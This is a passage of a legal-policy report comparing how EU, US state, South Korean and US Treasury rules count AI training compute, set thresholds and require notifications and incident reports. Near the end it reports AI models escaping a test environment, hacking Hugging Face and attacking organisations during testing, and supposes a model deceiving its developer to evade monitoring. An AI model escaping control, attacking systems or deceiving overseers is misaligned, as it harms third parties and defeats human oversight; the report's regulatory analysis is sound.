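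Counting places instead of documents gives different results depending on how the EU is treated. If the EU counts once, three of the more than 80 places the OECD covers have a compute threshold, which is less than 4%. If each member state counts separately, because the AI Act applies there, the total is 29, or roughly a third. The OECD database provides no basis for choosing between these figures. As Schwab and colleagues point out, inventories of this kind often record that an instrument exists without recording which duties it imposes, so finding a threshold still requires reading each text.

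The researchers' own sample of twenty jurisdictions is smaller, but they did consult the texts, and they recorded when a search found nothing. Two of the twenty (10%) have their own compute threshold. The total rises to four (20%) if France and Germany are included because the EU Act binds companies there. The researchers chose the jurisdictions for regional spread and for the languages they could read, and they caution against generalising from the sample.

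## What each law counts as training compute

All six regimes compare a model's training compute with a threshold, but they define the total differently. They all count pre-training. The EU has a detailed annex on what else to include, the American states cover this in a sentence, and the South Korean and US Treasury rules have only a few words on it.

A hypothetical language model, Model M, illustrates the differences. Its developer used 7 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, 1.5 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data (training text written by an AI model), and 1 × 10^25 on experimental runs whose results it discarded. The total is 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP, but no regime clearly counts all four amounts.

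### Where the counting rules come from

Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used to train a model. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends this to activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turns this into a general rule that a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The annex also lists types of compute that a provider can leave out, and the Commission says this list may change as technology evolves.

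The guidelines define training compute more narrowly for the 10^23 FLOP criterion, which helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters counts towards it. Compute used to generate synthetic data therefore counts towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold but not towards the 10^23 criterion.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published a study by outside experts that proposes a different definition. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) counts a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. These are the experts' own views, and the Commission did not follow them on every point.

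The three state laws are much less detailed. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the total to include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York took this definition almost word for word from California. Illinois also counts the original run and material modifications to an earlier model, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. Because "include" usually introduces examples rather than a complete list, lawyers can argue either way about activities the definition doesn't mention.

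Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act also refers to "cumulative" compute, which suggests that later stages of training count as well as the first. That wording leaves unclear whether compute used to produce training data also counts, though a notice from the Ministry of Science and ICT may specify this. The US outbound investment rule, which refers to the computational operations used to train a system, is unclear on the same point.

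### Types of operation

The EU Act and the Korean decree count floating-point operations. The state laws count "integer or floating-point operations", and the Treasury rule's term, "computational operations", is broad enough to cover both. Commentary sometimes omits integer operations, as Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* does when describing California's threshold.

The difference has little effect today because most training uses floating-point arithmetic. It would matter if developers started using integer arithmetic for much of training, because the state laws clearly count integer operations, while the EU and Korean texts, read literally, count only floating-point ones. The European Commission could still argue that integer operations count under its general rule, which includes all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

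Developers also choose how precisely to store each number. A chip can typically do about twice as many operations per second when it uses 16 bits per number instead of 32. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues recommend the same, because a model trained at 32 bits performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of operations at 16 bits. The state definitions don't mention precision, but they count operations, so a low-precision operation should count as one full operation.

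### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Training after pre-training counts in the EU and in the three states, and probably in South Korea because of the word "cumulative". The Treasury rule doesn't list stages, but fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are training in the ordinary sense.

Whether a law counts post-training compute used to make little difference. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on example answers took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1% of what its pre-training took. But DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason through problems step by step, used about 20% of its compute after pre-training. For Model M, reinforcement learning makes up 22% of the compute for pre-training and reinforcement learning combined.

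In reinforcement learning, counting only the parameter updates and not the model's practice attempts could miss nearly all the compute. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP of search to choose one move, about 540 times the 10^11 FLOP it used to train on that move.

The search counts under the study's second question because the moves depended on what the program had learned. It would also count under the Commission's general rule because the practice games improved the program. The New York text refers to computing "for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally covers both parts. Model M's 2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore includes the model's practice attempts.

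### Synthetic data

In the EU, a provider counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, including samples it later rejects, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a model generates 100 samples and the provider trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the provider could not have selected those ten without the others.

The European Commission bases this rule on recital 111, which names synthetic data generation as one of the activities that improve a model. The Joint Research Centre study describes research that supports this claim, in which fine-tuning a small model on high-quality synthetic data raised its score on a mathematical reasoning test from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. The rule makes an exception for public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

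Erben and colleagues recommend excluding the compute used to generate synthetic data from the training total. Their definition builds on guidance from an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and they describe this guidance as a consensus among several leading AI developers. Their main reason for the exclusion is that synthetic data is separate from any one model. A developer can store it, reuse it and train several models on it, as with text written by people. They therefore see generating it as closer to assembling a data set than to training. They also argue that a company that makes its own data should not get a different total from one that buys similar data.

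Measuring the compute used to generate training data is also a problem. One developer might generate ten answers for each one it keeps, while another generates 100. If the same model writes all the answers and they are the same length, the second developer uses ten times as much compute per answer kept, although the two data sets may be equally useful for training. A developer may also be unable to find out how much compute went into data from other sources. UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-written answers used to train models on human preferences, came from 17 models, and the companies behind many of them have not disclosed their compute.

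The Commission's rule addresses part of this by specifying that rejected samples count and that public collections fall under the exception. It doesn't make the totals easier to compare, and a buyer of private data may still lack the information to apply it. But leaving out all synthetic data would omit a growing amount of the work that improves models, and the total is supposed to indicate that work. The study acknowledges that its advice conflicts with recital 111. A provider in the EU should therefore expect the Commission to count private synthetic data, although the Court of Justice could interpret Article 51 differently.

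Developers also benefit from a stable definition. The study gives the example of a company that trains a model with a new technique that the current definition does not cover, and plans its release on that basis. If the definition changes before release, the company may have to meet duties it had not prepared for.

The state laws do not settle whether the computation used to generate synthetic training data counts, and no court has decided the question. A regulator could argue that "trained using" 10^26 operations covers all the computation that training required, including generating the data, and that the list of stages is open-ended. A developer could reply that everything on the list changes a model's parameters, whereas generating text does not. The developer could add that the states chose different words even though the EU's recital already named synthetic data when they wrote their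 laws. The developer's argument seems somewhat stronger.

### Discarded runs and testing

The Commission leaves out compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". The exclusion covers exploratory research that leads to a better training technique, and failed attempts to generate synthetic data whose results the developer throws away. It also covers Model M's discarded runs. Erben and colleagues exclude these runs too, arguing that such experiments add to general knowledge and not directly to one model's capabilities.

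In the EU, the compute used on samples that a developer rejects while putting together a data set counts if the developer trains the model on the rest. If the developer abandons the whole data set as a failed experiment, none of the compute used to put it together counts.

The New York text refers to "the original training run" in the singular, and to the computing power used to train the frontier model itself. On an ordinary reading, this leaves out experiments that produced other models. The Korean and Treasury rules also refer to compute used to train a system, so they probably leave out those experiments too. But none of these texts expressly excludes discarded runs, so they could still be read to include them.

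Some discarded work is harder to classify. If a run goes wrong, the developer may restart from a copy of the model saved a week earlier. The lost week of training was part of the original run, but none of its updates are in the final model. Neither the Commission's list nor the New York definition mentions this case. The Commission's general rule suggests that the lost week's compute doesn't count, while New York's reference to the original run suggests that it does.

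In the EU, a provider doesn't count compute used for evaluations or red-teaming, because these measure a model without improving it. The Joint Research Centre study advises against also exempting training meant to make a model safer, since this is often hard to separate from training that makes the model more capable.

### Model M under each definition

| Part of Model M | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | California, New York and Illinois | South Korea | US outbound rule |
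|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, 7 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning, 2 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts | Counts | Probably counts | Probably counts |
| Synthetic data, 1.5 × 10^25 | Counts unless public | Does not count | Open | Open | Open |
| Discarded runs, 1 × 10^25 | Does not count | Does not count | Probably does not count | Probably does not count | Probably does not count |
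| Likely total | 1.05 × 10^26 if the data is private | 9 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 or 1.05 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 or 1.05 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 or 1.05 × 10^26 |
| Result | Above 10^25 | Above 10^25 | Depends on synthetic data | Depends on synthetic data and two further criteria | Above 10^25 |

Pre-training and reinforcement learning together come to 9 × 10^25, below the 10^26 threshold. Adding the synthetic data brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26. Whether Model M is a frontier model in California therefore depends on one unsettled clause, and the same will be true in New York and Illinois from January 2027. If the developer has no other frontier model, whether it has any duties under those laws also depends on that clause.

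Whether synthetic data counts makes no difference to Model M in the EU, because the model passed the threshold of 10^25 FLOP a seventh of the way through pre-training. It would matter for a model that used a tenth as much compute at every stage, for a total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP without synthetic data and 1.05 × 10^25 with it. Under the Commission's guidelines, that model would be above the threshold if the data is private.

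Counting discarded runs but not synthetic data would give exactly 10^26, which, as the laws are written, meets South Korea's threshold but not those of the American states.

Erben and colleagues suggest that, unless the regulator asks, providers should not have to track in detail activities that together make up less than 20% of training compute. This would save work for providers whose models are far from any threshold, but synthetic data is only 14% of Model M's larger total and still determines whether a 10^26 law applies.

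### Distilled and merged models

When a developer distils a "teacher" model into a "student", the European Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data with the teacher, under its rule on synthetic data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. For example, suppose a developer trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, then uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP to generate the teacher's answers and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train the student on them. The student's total is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

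The Joint Research Centre study treats distillation differently from ordinary synthetic data. It counts the compute used to run the teacher model when the teacher supplies "soft labels" (its probabilities for each possible answer), but it also lists distillation among the questions that need further study.

The state laws don't mention distillation. New York's original act did, and the removal of that reference makes it hard to argue there that the compute used to train a teacher model counts toward the student's total. In California, there is a weak argument for counting it, on the grounds that the teacher is a "preceding foundation model" and distillation is a material modification of it. The argument is weak because a student normally has its own parameters and training it leaves the teacher unchanged.

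The Commission also excludes the compute used to train auxiliary models, such as a reward model, which scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Running auxiliary models is often a tiny part of the total. For Tülu 405B, an openly documented model, Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of training on preferred answers took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, including running a frozen copy of the model for comparison. Training the original model took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 80,000 times as much.

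A merged model combines the parameters of several models, for example by averaging them. The Commission adds up the compute used to train the merged parameters. The study recommends counting any shared base model only once. If a developer trains a base model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, makes two specialised versions with a further 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and merges them, the total is 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding the two versions' full totals would count the base model twice and give 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

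The two approaches give different totals when a developer combines finished models into a larger one. The study considers ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, combined into a single mixture-of-experts model. It recommends using the highest figure among the components, 10^25, because combining existing models doesn't necessarily create new capabilities. It also says regulators may need to reconsider this approach if it leads to undercounting. The Commission's guidelines require a provider to include the compute used to produce any existing parameters it builds into a new model, so the total would be 10^26. The state definitions have no rule on merging, so it is unclear whether they count one component or all ten.

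If a developer keeps several models separate and sends each request to the most suitable one, the study doesn't add their totals together, because no new set of parameters exists.

### Training after release

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the EU count continues after a provider releases a model, although Recital 111's reference to activities before deployment could suggest otherwise. The guidelines say that a model's life cycle starts with the large pre-training run and includes all later development by the provider. A provider below the threshold must monitor its compute throughout the life cycle. If it releases a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later uses another 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^25 and the systemic-risk presumption applies.

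The state laws refer to "any subsequent" fine-tuning and set no cut-off date. If Model M's developer released it and then used another 1.5 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.05 × 10^26 even without synthetic data, and Model M would be a frontier model on either reading. The word "cumulative" in South Korea's law probably has the same effect.

Computation used to answer users' questions doesn't count because it isn't training, even when a model uses a great deal of it to improve each answer. Erben and colleagues consider such heavy use outside the purpose of a training threshold, unless the developer uses the same technique in training.

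If a developer trains a model on answers that the model originally generated for users, it is unclear whether the computation used to generate them counts as training compute. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data, read literally, covers that computation. But the recital concerns activities intended to improve the model, and the developer produced those answers to serve customers.

### Modification by another company

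The rules above are written for cases where one company does all the training. When another company modifies a model, the Commission uses the one-third rule as an indicative test of whether that company becomes a provider. The rule compares the compute used for the modification with the compute used to train the original model.

Model M's EU total, including private synthetic data, is 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, and one-third of that is 3.5 × 10^25. A software company that fine-tunes Model M with 5 × 10^24 FLOP is well below this figure, so it does not become a provider. If it used 4 × 10^25, it would become one. Since Model M has systemic risk, the Act would presume that the modified version does too, and the company would have to notify the Commission and meet the extra duties. Its documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data would need to cover only the modification.

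If the company can't be expected to know how much compute the original took and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute one-third of the relevant threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for an original with systemic risk (one-third of 10^25) and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models (one-third of 10^23).

Under this substitute, the software company's duties can depend on what Model M's developer has disclosed. The company used 5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 5% of Model M's compute, so it is not a provider if it knows Model M's total. If it has no way to find out the total, it counts as a provider because it used more than 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

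The European Commission uses a proportion because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. Companies modifying larger models would therefore reach a fixed threshold with less data. The Commission expects a modification above one-third to change the model significantly, in ways the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen. It acknowledges that few modifications are currently that large. A company may fine-tune a model through the original developer's service without holding its parameters. The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment of who modified the model, in which control over the parameters may be an important factor.

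California has no such rule, and it is unclear whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model becomes a frontier developer. Suppose the original model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and the second company adds 5 × 10^24. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the total for a frontier model includes both initial training and later modifications. The modified model is therefore probably still a frontier model, but that doesn't settle the second company's status.

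New York's version of the shared definition defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. On a narrow reading, the company must have used more than 10^26 operations itself, so 5 × 10^24 is far too little. On a broader reading, the original training run counts toward the threshold no matter who carried it out, so even a small business that fine-tuned a downloadable frontier model would be a frontier developer.

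The narrow reading is more convincing because the condition about computing power would have no purpose if everyone who trained a frontier model automatically met it. Summaries of the law can leave this condition out. For example, Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, without mentioning the company's own use of compute. The broader reading may have more support in Illinois, where the definition covers anyone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model.

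California's vetoed SB 1047 avoided this problem by setting a separate threshold for fine-tuning, at 3 × 10^25 operations. A company that used 5 × 10^24 operations to fine-tune a model could have seen immediately that it was below the threshold.

### Totals mistaken for speeds, and other errors

Even when a law's definition is clear, a translation or summary can change what the number measures. South Korea's threshold is a total of 10^26 operations, but an English version that gives it as 10^26 floating-point operations "per second" turns it into a speed. A developer would need about 320 billion A100 chips, running at their rated speed, to compute that fast, while 50,000 of those chips could perform a total of 10^26 operations in about 74 days.

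The word "cumulative" in Article 32 shows that the Korean threshold measures total training compute, so "per second" should not be read literally. If it were, the safety duties would apply to nobody. The CSIS comparison of frontier AI rules also wrongly treats the thresholds in the American state bills as per-second rates.

Some sources also misprint the exponents. The New York State Senate text prints the threshold as "10º26", with a small raised letter instead of a raised 26, and a law-firm alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, reproduces it with a degree sign. The intended figure is almost certainly 10^26, because the amendment copied California's definition and Cooley gives the number correctly. Some copies of the Commission's guidelines omit the superscripts, so 10^25 FLOP appears as "1025" FLOP.

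Llama 3.1 405B, released more than a year before California adopted its law, had already reached more than a third of the law's compute threshold. Brookings therefore overstates the gap between the threshold and current models. It states that no current foundation model meets the threshold, which it places several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the current generation.

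## What must be reported, when and to whom

Only the EU clearly requires a developer to tell an authority how much compute it used for training. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea use training compute to decide who has duties, then require other things, such as safety frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports.

### The European Union: the figure and the method

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once its model passes 10^25 FLOP or it becomes known that the model will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the two weeks will usually begin before training does. In its guidelines, the Commission tells providers to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run, because they have already allocated the computing resources by then.

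Under the guidelines, the provider's notice must também give its compute estimate in FLOP to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it, including any approximations. For Llama 3.1 405B, the provider would report 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and could give the 6ND formula as its method.

If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can fine the provider and designate the model once it learns of the model. The extra duties still apply from the moment the model met the condition, so failing to notify does not delay them. When the Commission designates a model on the Annex XIII criteria instead, the duties begin when it informs the provider. That provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after any refusal.

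The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Article 52 does not require the list to include compute figures, so the public may learn that a model is listed without learning its total training compute.

Providers of smaller general-purpose models must also record their training compute, but they only have to disclose it if asked. Annex XI to the Act includes it in the technical documentation, which the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) or a national authority can request. A regulator may therefore never see the figure for a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Free and open-source models below the systemic-risk level are exempt from this documentation duty unless the provider charges for commercial use.

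The provider of a model above the threshold must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Under the guidelines, these include serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of the model's parameters or the model copying its own parameters out of the company's systems. They also include incidents that lead to events such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act sets no deadline in days, but the EU's voluntary code of practice gives its signatories between 2 and 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm.

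The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover.

### Contesting the presumption

A provider that wants its model exempt from the extra duties must send its arguments with the notice and supply evidence for them. The guidelines call for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model doesn't exist yet, and strongly recommend adding details such as the model's architecture, number of parameters and training data. Since the notice is often due before training, a provider may have to rely on predictions of its model's performance.

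When the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones, it also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a stronger case for exemption than one whose model used 9 × 10^25. The Commission won't accept safety measures as a reason for exemption, because a model with good safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce. The provider can use those measures later to meet its duty to reduce risks.

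Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision and lets it see the file and respond. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the provider must meet the extra duties while it waits.

The provider of an exempt model must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the exemption change substantially, or if the information it was based on turns out to be incomplete or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also use the Annex XIII criteria to designate an exempt model later.

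### The American states: reports without the figure

None of the three state laws includes training compute in the reports it requires. In California, the California Legislature's text lists what every frontier developer must publish in a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model:

- the developer's website and a way to contact it
- the release date
- the languages and types of output the model supports
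- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use

A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under its safety framework. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

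The developer must also publish its safety framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. It may redact trade secrets and security details from its published documents, but must keep the unredacted information for five years.

California requires frontier developers to report less to officials than they must publish. A large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Every frontier developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According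 to the National Law Review, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer.

From January 2027, New York will require similar frameworks, transparency reports and summaries, but will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

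Illinois has the same two maximum penalties and the same 72-hour reporting deadline. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the 72 hours begin when a developer has "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't wait until it has finished investigating. It must report to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

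Illinois is the only one of the three that requires annual independent audits, as Morrison Foerster points out. From 2028 a large frontier developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company, and can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor may read the unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act. The auditor's report must assess whether the company has substantially complied, describe material deviations and evaluate internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the agency and the attorney general.

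An auditor may well ask for the compute total, for example to check which of the company's models the act covers. But the audit report doesn't have to include the total, so the total may go no further than the auditor.

The disclosure statement that large developers must file in Illinois doesn't include how much compute they used to train a model. It covers the company's identity, its business locations in the state, certain owners and its contacts for regulators, according to the National Law Review. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Only companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations have to file, so a filing shows that the company has done one or the other.

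### South Korea: results of risk work

Under Article 32 of the AI Basic Act, a company with a covered system must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life. The company must also have a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results of both to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act doesn't list the compute figure among those results, but the ministry sets the details of the submission by notice, so it could ask for the figure without a change in the law. Foreign companies above certain size limits must appoint a representative in South Korea, who handles the submission.

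South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry can fine a company that neglects its Article 32 duties only if the company ignores an order to correct the problem. The ministry's grace period for fines runs until at least 22 January 2027. For a company with $2 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $60 million, about 3,000 times South Korea's.

### What an American investor files

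Under the US outbound investment rule, an investor in a Chinese AI company must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing a notifiable deal. If the investor discovers only later that a deal was notifiable or prohibited, the 30 days run from the discovery. In the notice, the investor must identify the parties, describe the deal and its value, and explain which of the Chinese company's activities bring the deal under the rule.

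When compute is the only reason a deal is notifiable, the Treasury learns that the company is developing a system trained with more than 10^23 operations. The rule doesn't specifically require the investor to report the exact total, but the investor needs a fairly good idea of it, because a deal is prohibited above 10^25 operations even if the investor files a notice.

The civil penalty can reach about $378,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, and the government adjusts the dollar figure for inflation. A wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The Treasury can also order an investor to sell a prohibited holding.

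### A training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP

Norvale, a fictional company in California, had $2 billion in revenue in 2026 and has never trained a frontier model. On 1 February 2027 it finalizes its plan to train a general-purpose model using 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which it intends to release in the EU, South Korea and throughout the United States. Training starts on 1 March, staff begin using the model on 1 July, and the public release is on 1 October. Norvale discovers an incident on 1 November.

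| Stage | EU | California | New York | Illinois | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, 1 February | Notify the Commission by 15 February: 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and the method | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Training, from 1 March | Assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model | Publish a safety framework | Publish a safety framework | No framework until 2028 | Risk duties once the system meets all the criteria |
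| Internal use, from 1 July | Continue risk work | Summary of any internal-use risk assessment every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services | Same, to the new state office | Same, to the emergency management agency | Continue risk work |
| Release, 1 October | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data | Transparency report with risk summaries | Same, plus a disclosure statement | Same as New York, with the summaries in a machine-readable format | Results of risk work to the ministry |
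| Incident, 1 November | Report to the AI Office without undue delay | Report within 15 days, by 16 November | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours, by 4 November | No fixed deadline in Article 32 |
| From 1 January 2028 | Duties continue | Duties continue | Duties continue | Safety framework and annual audits begin | Duties continue |

The two disclosure statements could be due earlier than the table shows, because the filing rules also cover development work in the state. If engineers in Norvale's Chicago office help build the model, the Illinois filing is due before that work starts, not in October.

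The model passes 10^26 operations halfway through training, but Norvale doesn't have to notify any state, because it has been a frontier developer since 1 March. The South Korean column assumes the system also meets the two criteria besides compute.

The Commission learns of the model at least two weeks before training starts, and seven and a half months before the public does. The notice it receives gives the compute total but only forecasts of what the model can do. California's first confidential report may arrive some months after internal use begins. By then Norvale has a real model to assess, but it doesn't have to state the compute total, so neither authority could work out from its own file what the other knows.

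### The same incident under different definitions

Each deadline in the table applies only if that regime covers the incident, and often not all of them do. Suppose Norvale discovers on 1 November that someone has copied the model's parameters, but nobody has been hurt. The EU's guidelines treat this as a serious cybersecurity breach, so Norvale must report it. In California and Illinois, theft of parameters is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so Norvale doesn't have to report the theft unless it meets another part of the definition. New York copied California's definitions, so the result there should be the same.

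Suppose the model deceived Norvale during ordinary use to get around its monitoring, in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. This is a critical safety incident in California and Illinois even if no harm followed. It's less clear that Norvale would have to report it as a serious incident in the EU, because the guidelines require a harmful event or a serious security breach, and the deception might cause neither.

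Official incident numbers are hard to compare because jurisdictions define incidents differently. If the AI Office received five reports in a year and California received two, the difference could come entirely from the definitions. Illinois plans to publish anonymised totals from January 2029, which will be comparable with California's but not with the EU's.

### A training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP

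If Norvale instead trains its model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, its duties in the EU are almost unchanged. It must still notify the Commission, giving the lower figure, and must assess risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. It has a better chance of contesting the presumption, because its training compute is only three times the threshold instead of twenty times.

In the three American states, Norvale is no longer a frontier developer, so it doesn't have to publish a framework or a transparency report, file a disclosure statement or hire an auditor. California and Illinois encourage developers to report critical incidents that involve smaller foundation models, but don't require it. Norvale has no Article 32 duties in South Korea either. California officials might first learn of the model from Norvale's launch announcement, eight months after the company notified the European Commission.

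A European regulator's list of advanced models can therefore include some that the American states have no record of.

### Complying once for several regimes

Illinois will accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own. Under section 17 of its act, the emergency management agency designates federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that have incident-reporting standards at least as strict as the state's, address catastrophic risk in an equivalent way, and require independent audits. A developer that wants to use this option declares its intent to the agency. If it then fails to meet the federal standard, it violates the Illinois act.

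No current federal law seems to qualify, because none requires frontier developers to have such audits. The clause would become useful if Congress passed a law like the FRONTIER Act without overriding state law. California's narrower clause lets its Office of Emergency Services accept a federal standard only for incident reporting.

Both clauses are limited to federal rules, so Norvale can't satisfy Illinois by showing that it complies with the EU AI Act, even though its notice to the Commission contains a figure that Illinois doesn't require. Compliance with American or South Korean law doesn't satisfy the EU's rules for general-purpose models either. The Commission does accept adherence to its own code of practice as evidence of compliance. The AI Office focuses on whether signatories follow the code, and may reduce a fine if they have carried out its commitments. A company that doesn't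 sign has to explain how its own measures meet the Act, and can expect more requests for information.

A company can still reuse much of its work across states. California and Illinois let a developer include the transparency report in a larger document, such as the system card many companies already publish with new models. One system card could cover both states and probably New York. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws so similar that they amount to a national standard in practice, since companies release these models across the country. A company that writes one set of documents for all three would need to meet the 72-hour deadline and prepare for the Illinois audit.

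### Enforcement so far

Most enforcement to date has been in the EU. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. It can fine a company merely for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office is small for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Days later, the EU announced 38 additional staff for the office as a whole (Financial Express, *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*).

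Within a month, the AI Office had used its new powers to send information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is more plausible because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported the requests on 26 August. The Commission confirmed them on 1 September without naming the companies (Boursorama, *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, 2026).

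One group of questions in the requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release, and the other concerned copyright. Mondaq reports that the copyright requests alone went to more than 30 companies, which had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. Boursorama gives the same number for both subjects together, so it is unclear how many companies received the safety questions. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. The AI Office must therefore have already had some idea of which companies were above the threshold. None of these accounts mentions a question about training compute.

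In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organisations during testing. Both companies told the Commission before telling the public. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked them in October for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

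The Commission had not formally opened an investigation by early December, though some reports used that word. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December and based on unnamed sources, reports that the Commission planned to begin proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

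The incidents happened during testing, and the Act has exemptions for research. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat them as failures to assess risk during internal research. If that argument succeeds, a company like Norvale will have enforceable duties in the EU well before its October release. Otherwise, the EU may learn the compute total before training but have little power over what happens between then and release.

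California's law might not have required developers to report these incidents. Nobody was reported killed or injured, so a developer would have had to report only if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's attorney general can already seek penalties, but New York and Illinois can't do so until 2027, and South Korea has suspended fines.

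Even in the EU, the provider supplies the compute figure. In November, several civil society groups, including The Future Society, argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Uuk reports that the groups want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including claims about compute.

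## Estimating the figure and finding which models exceed it

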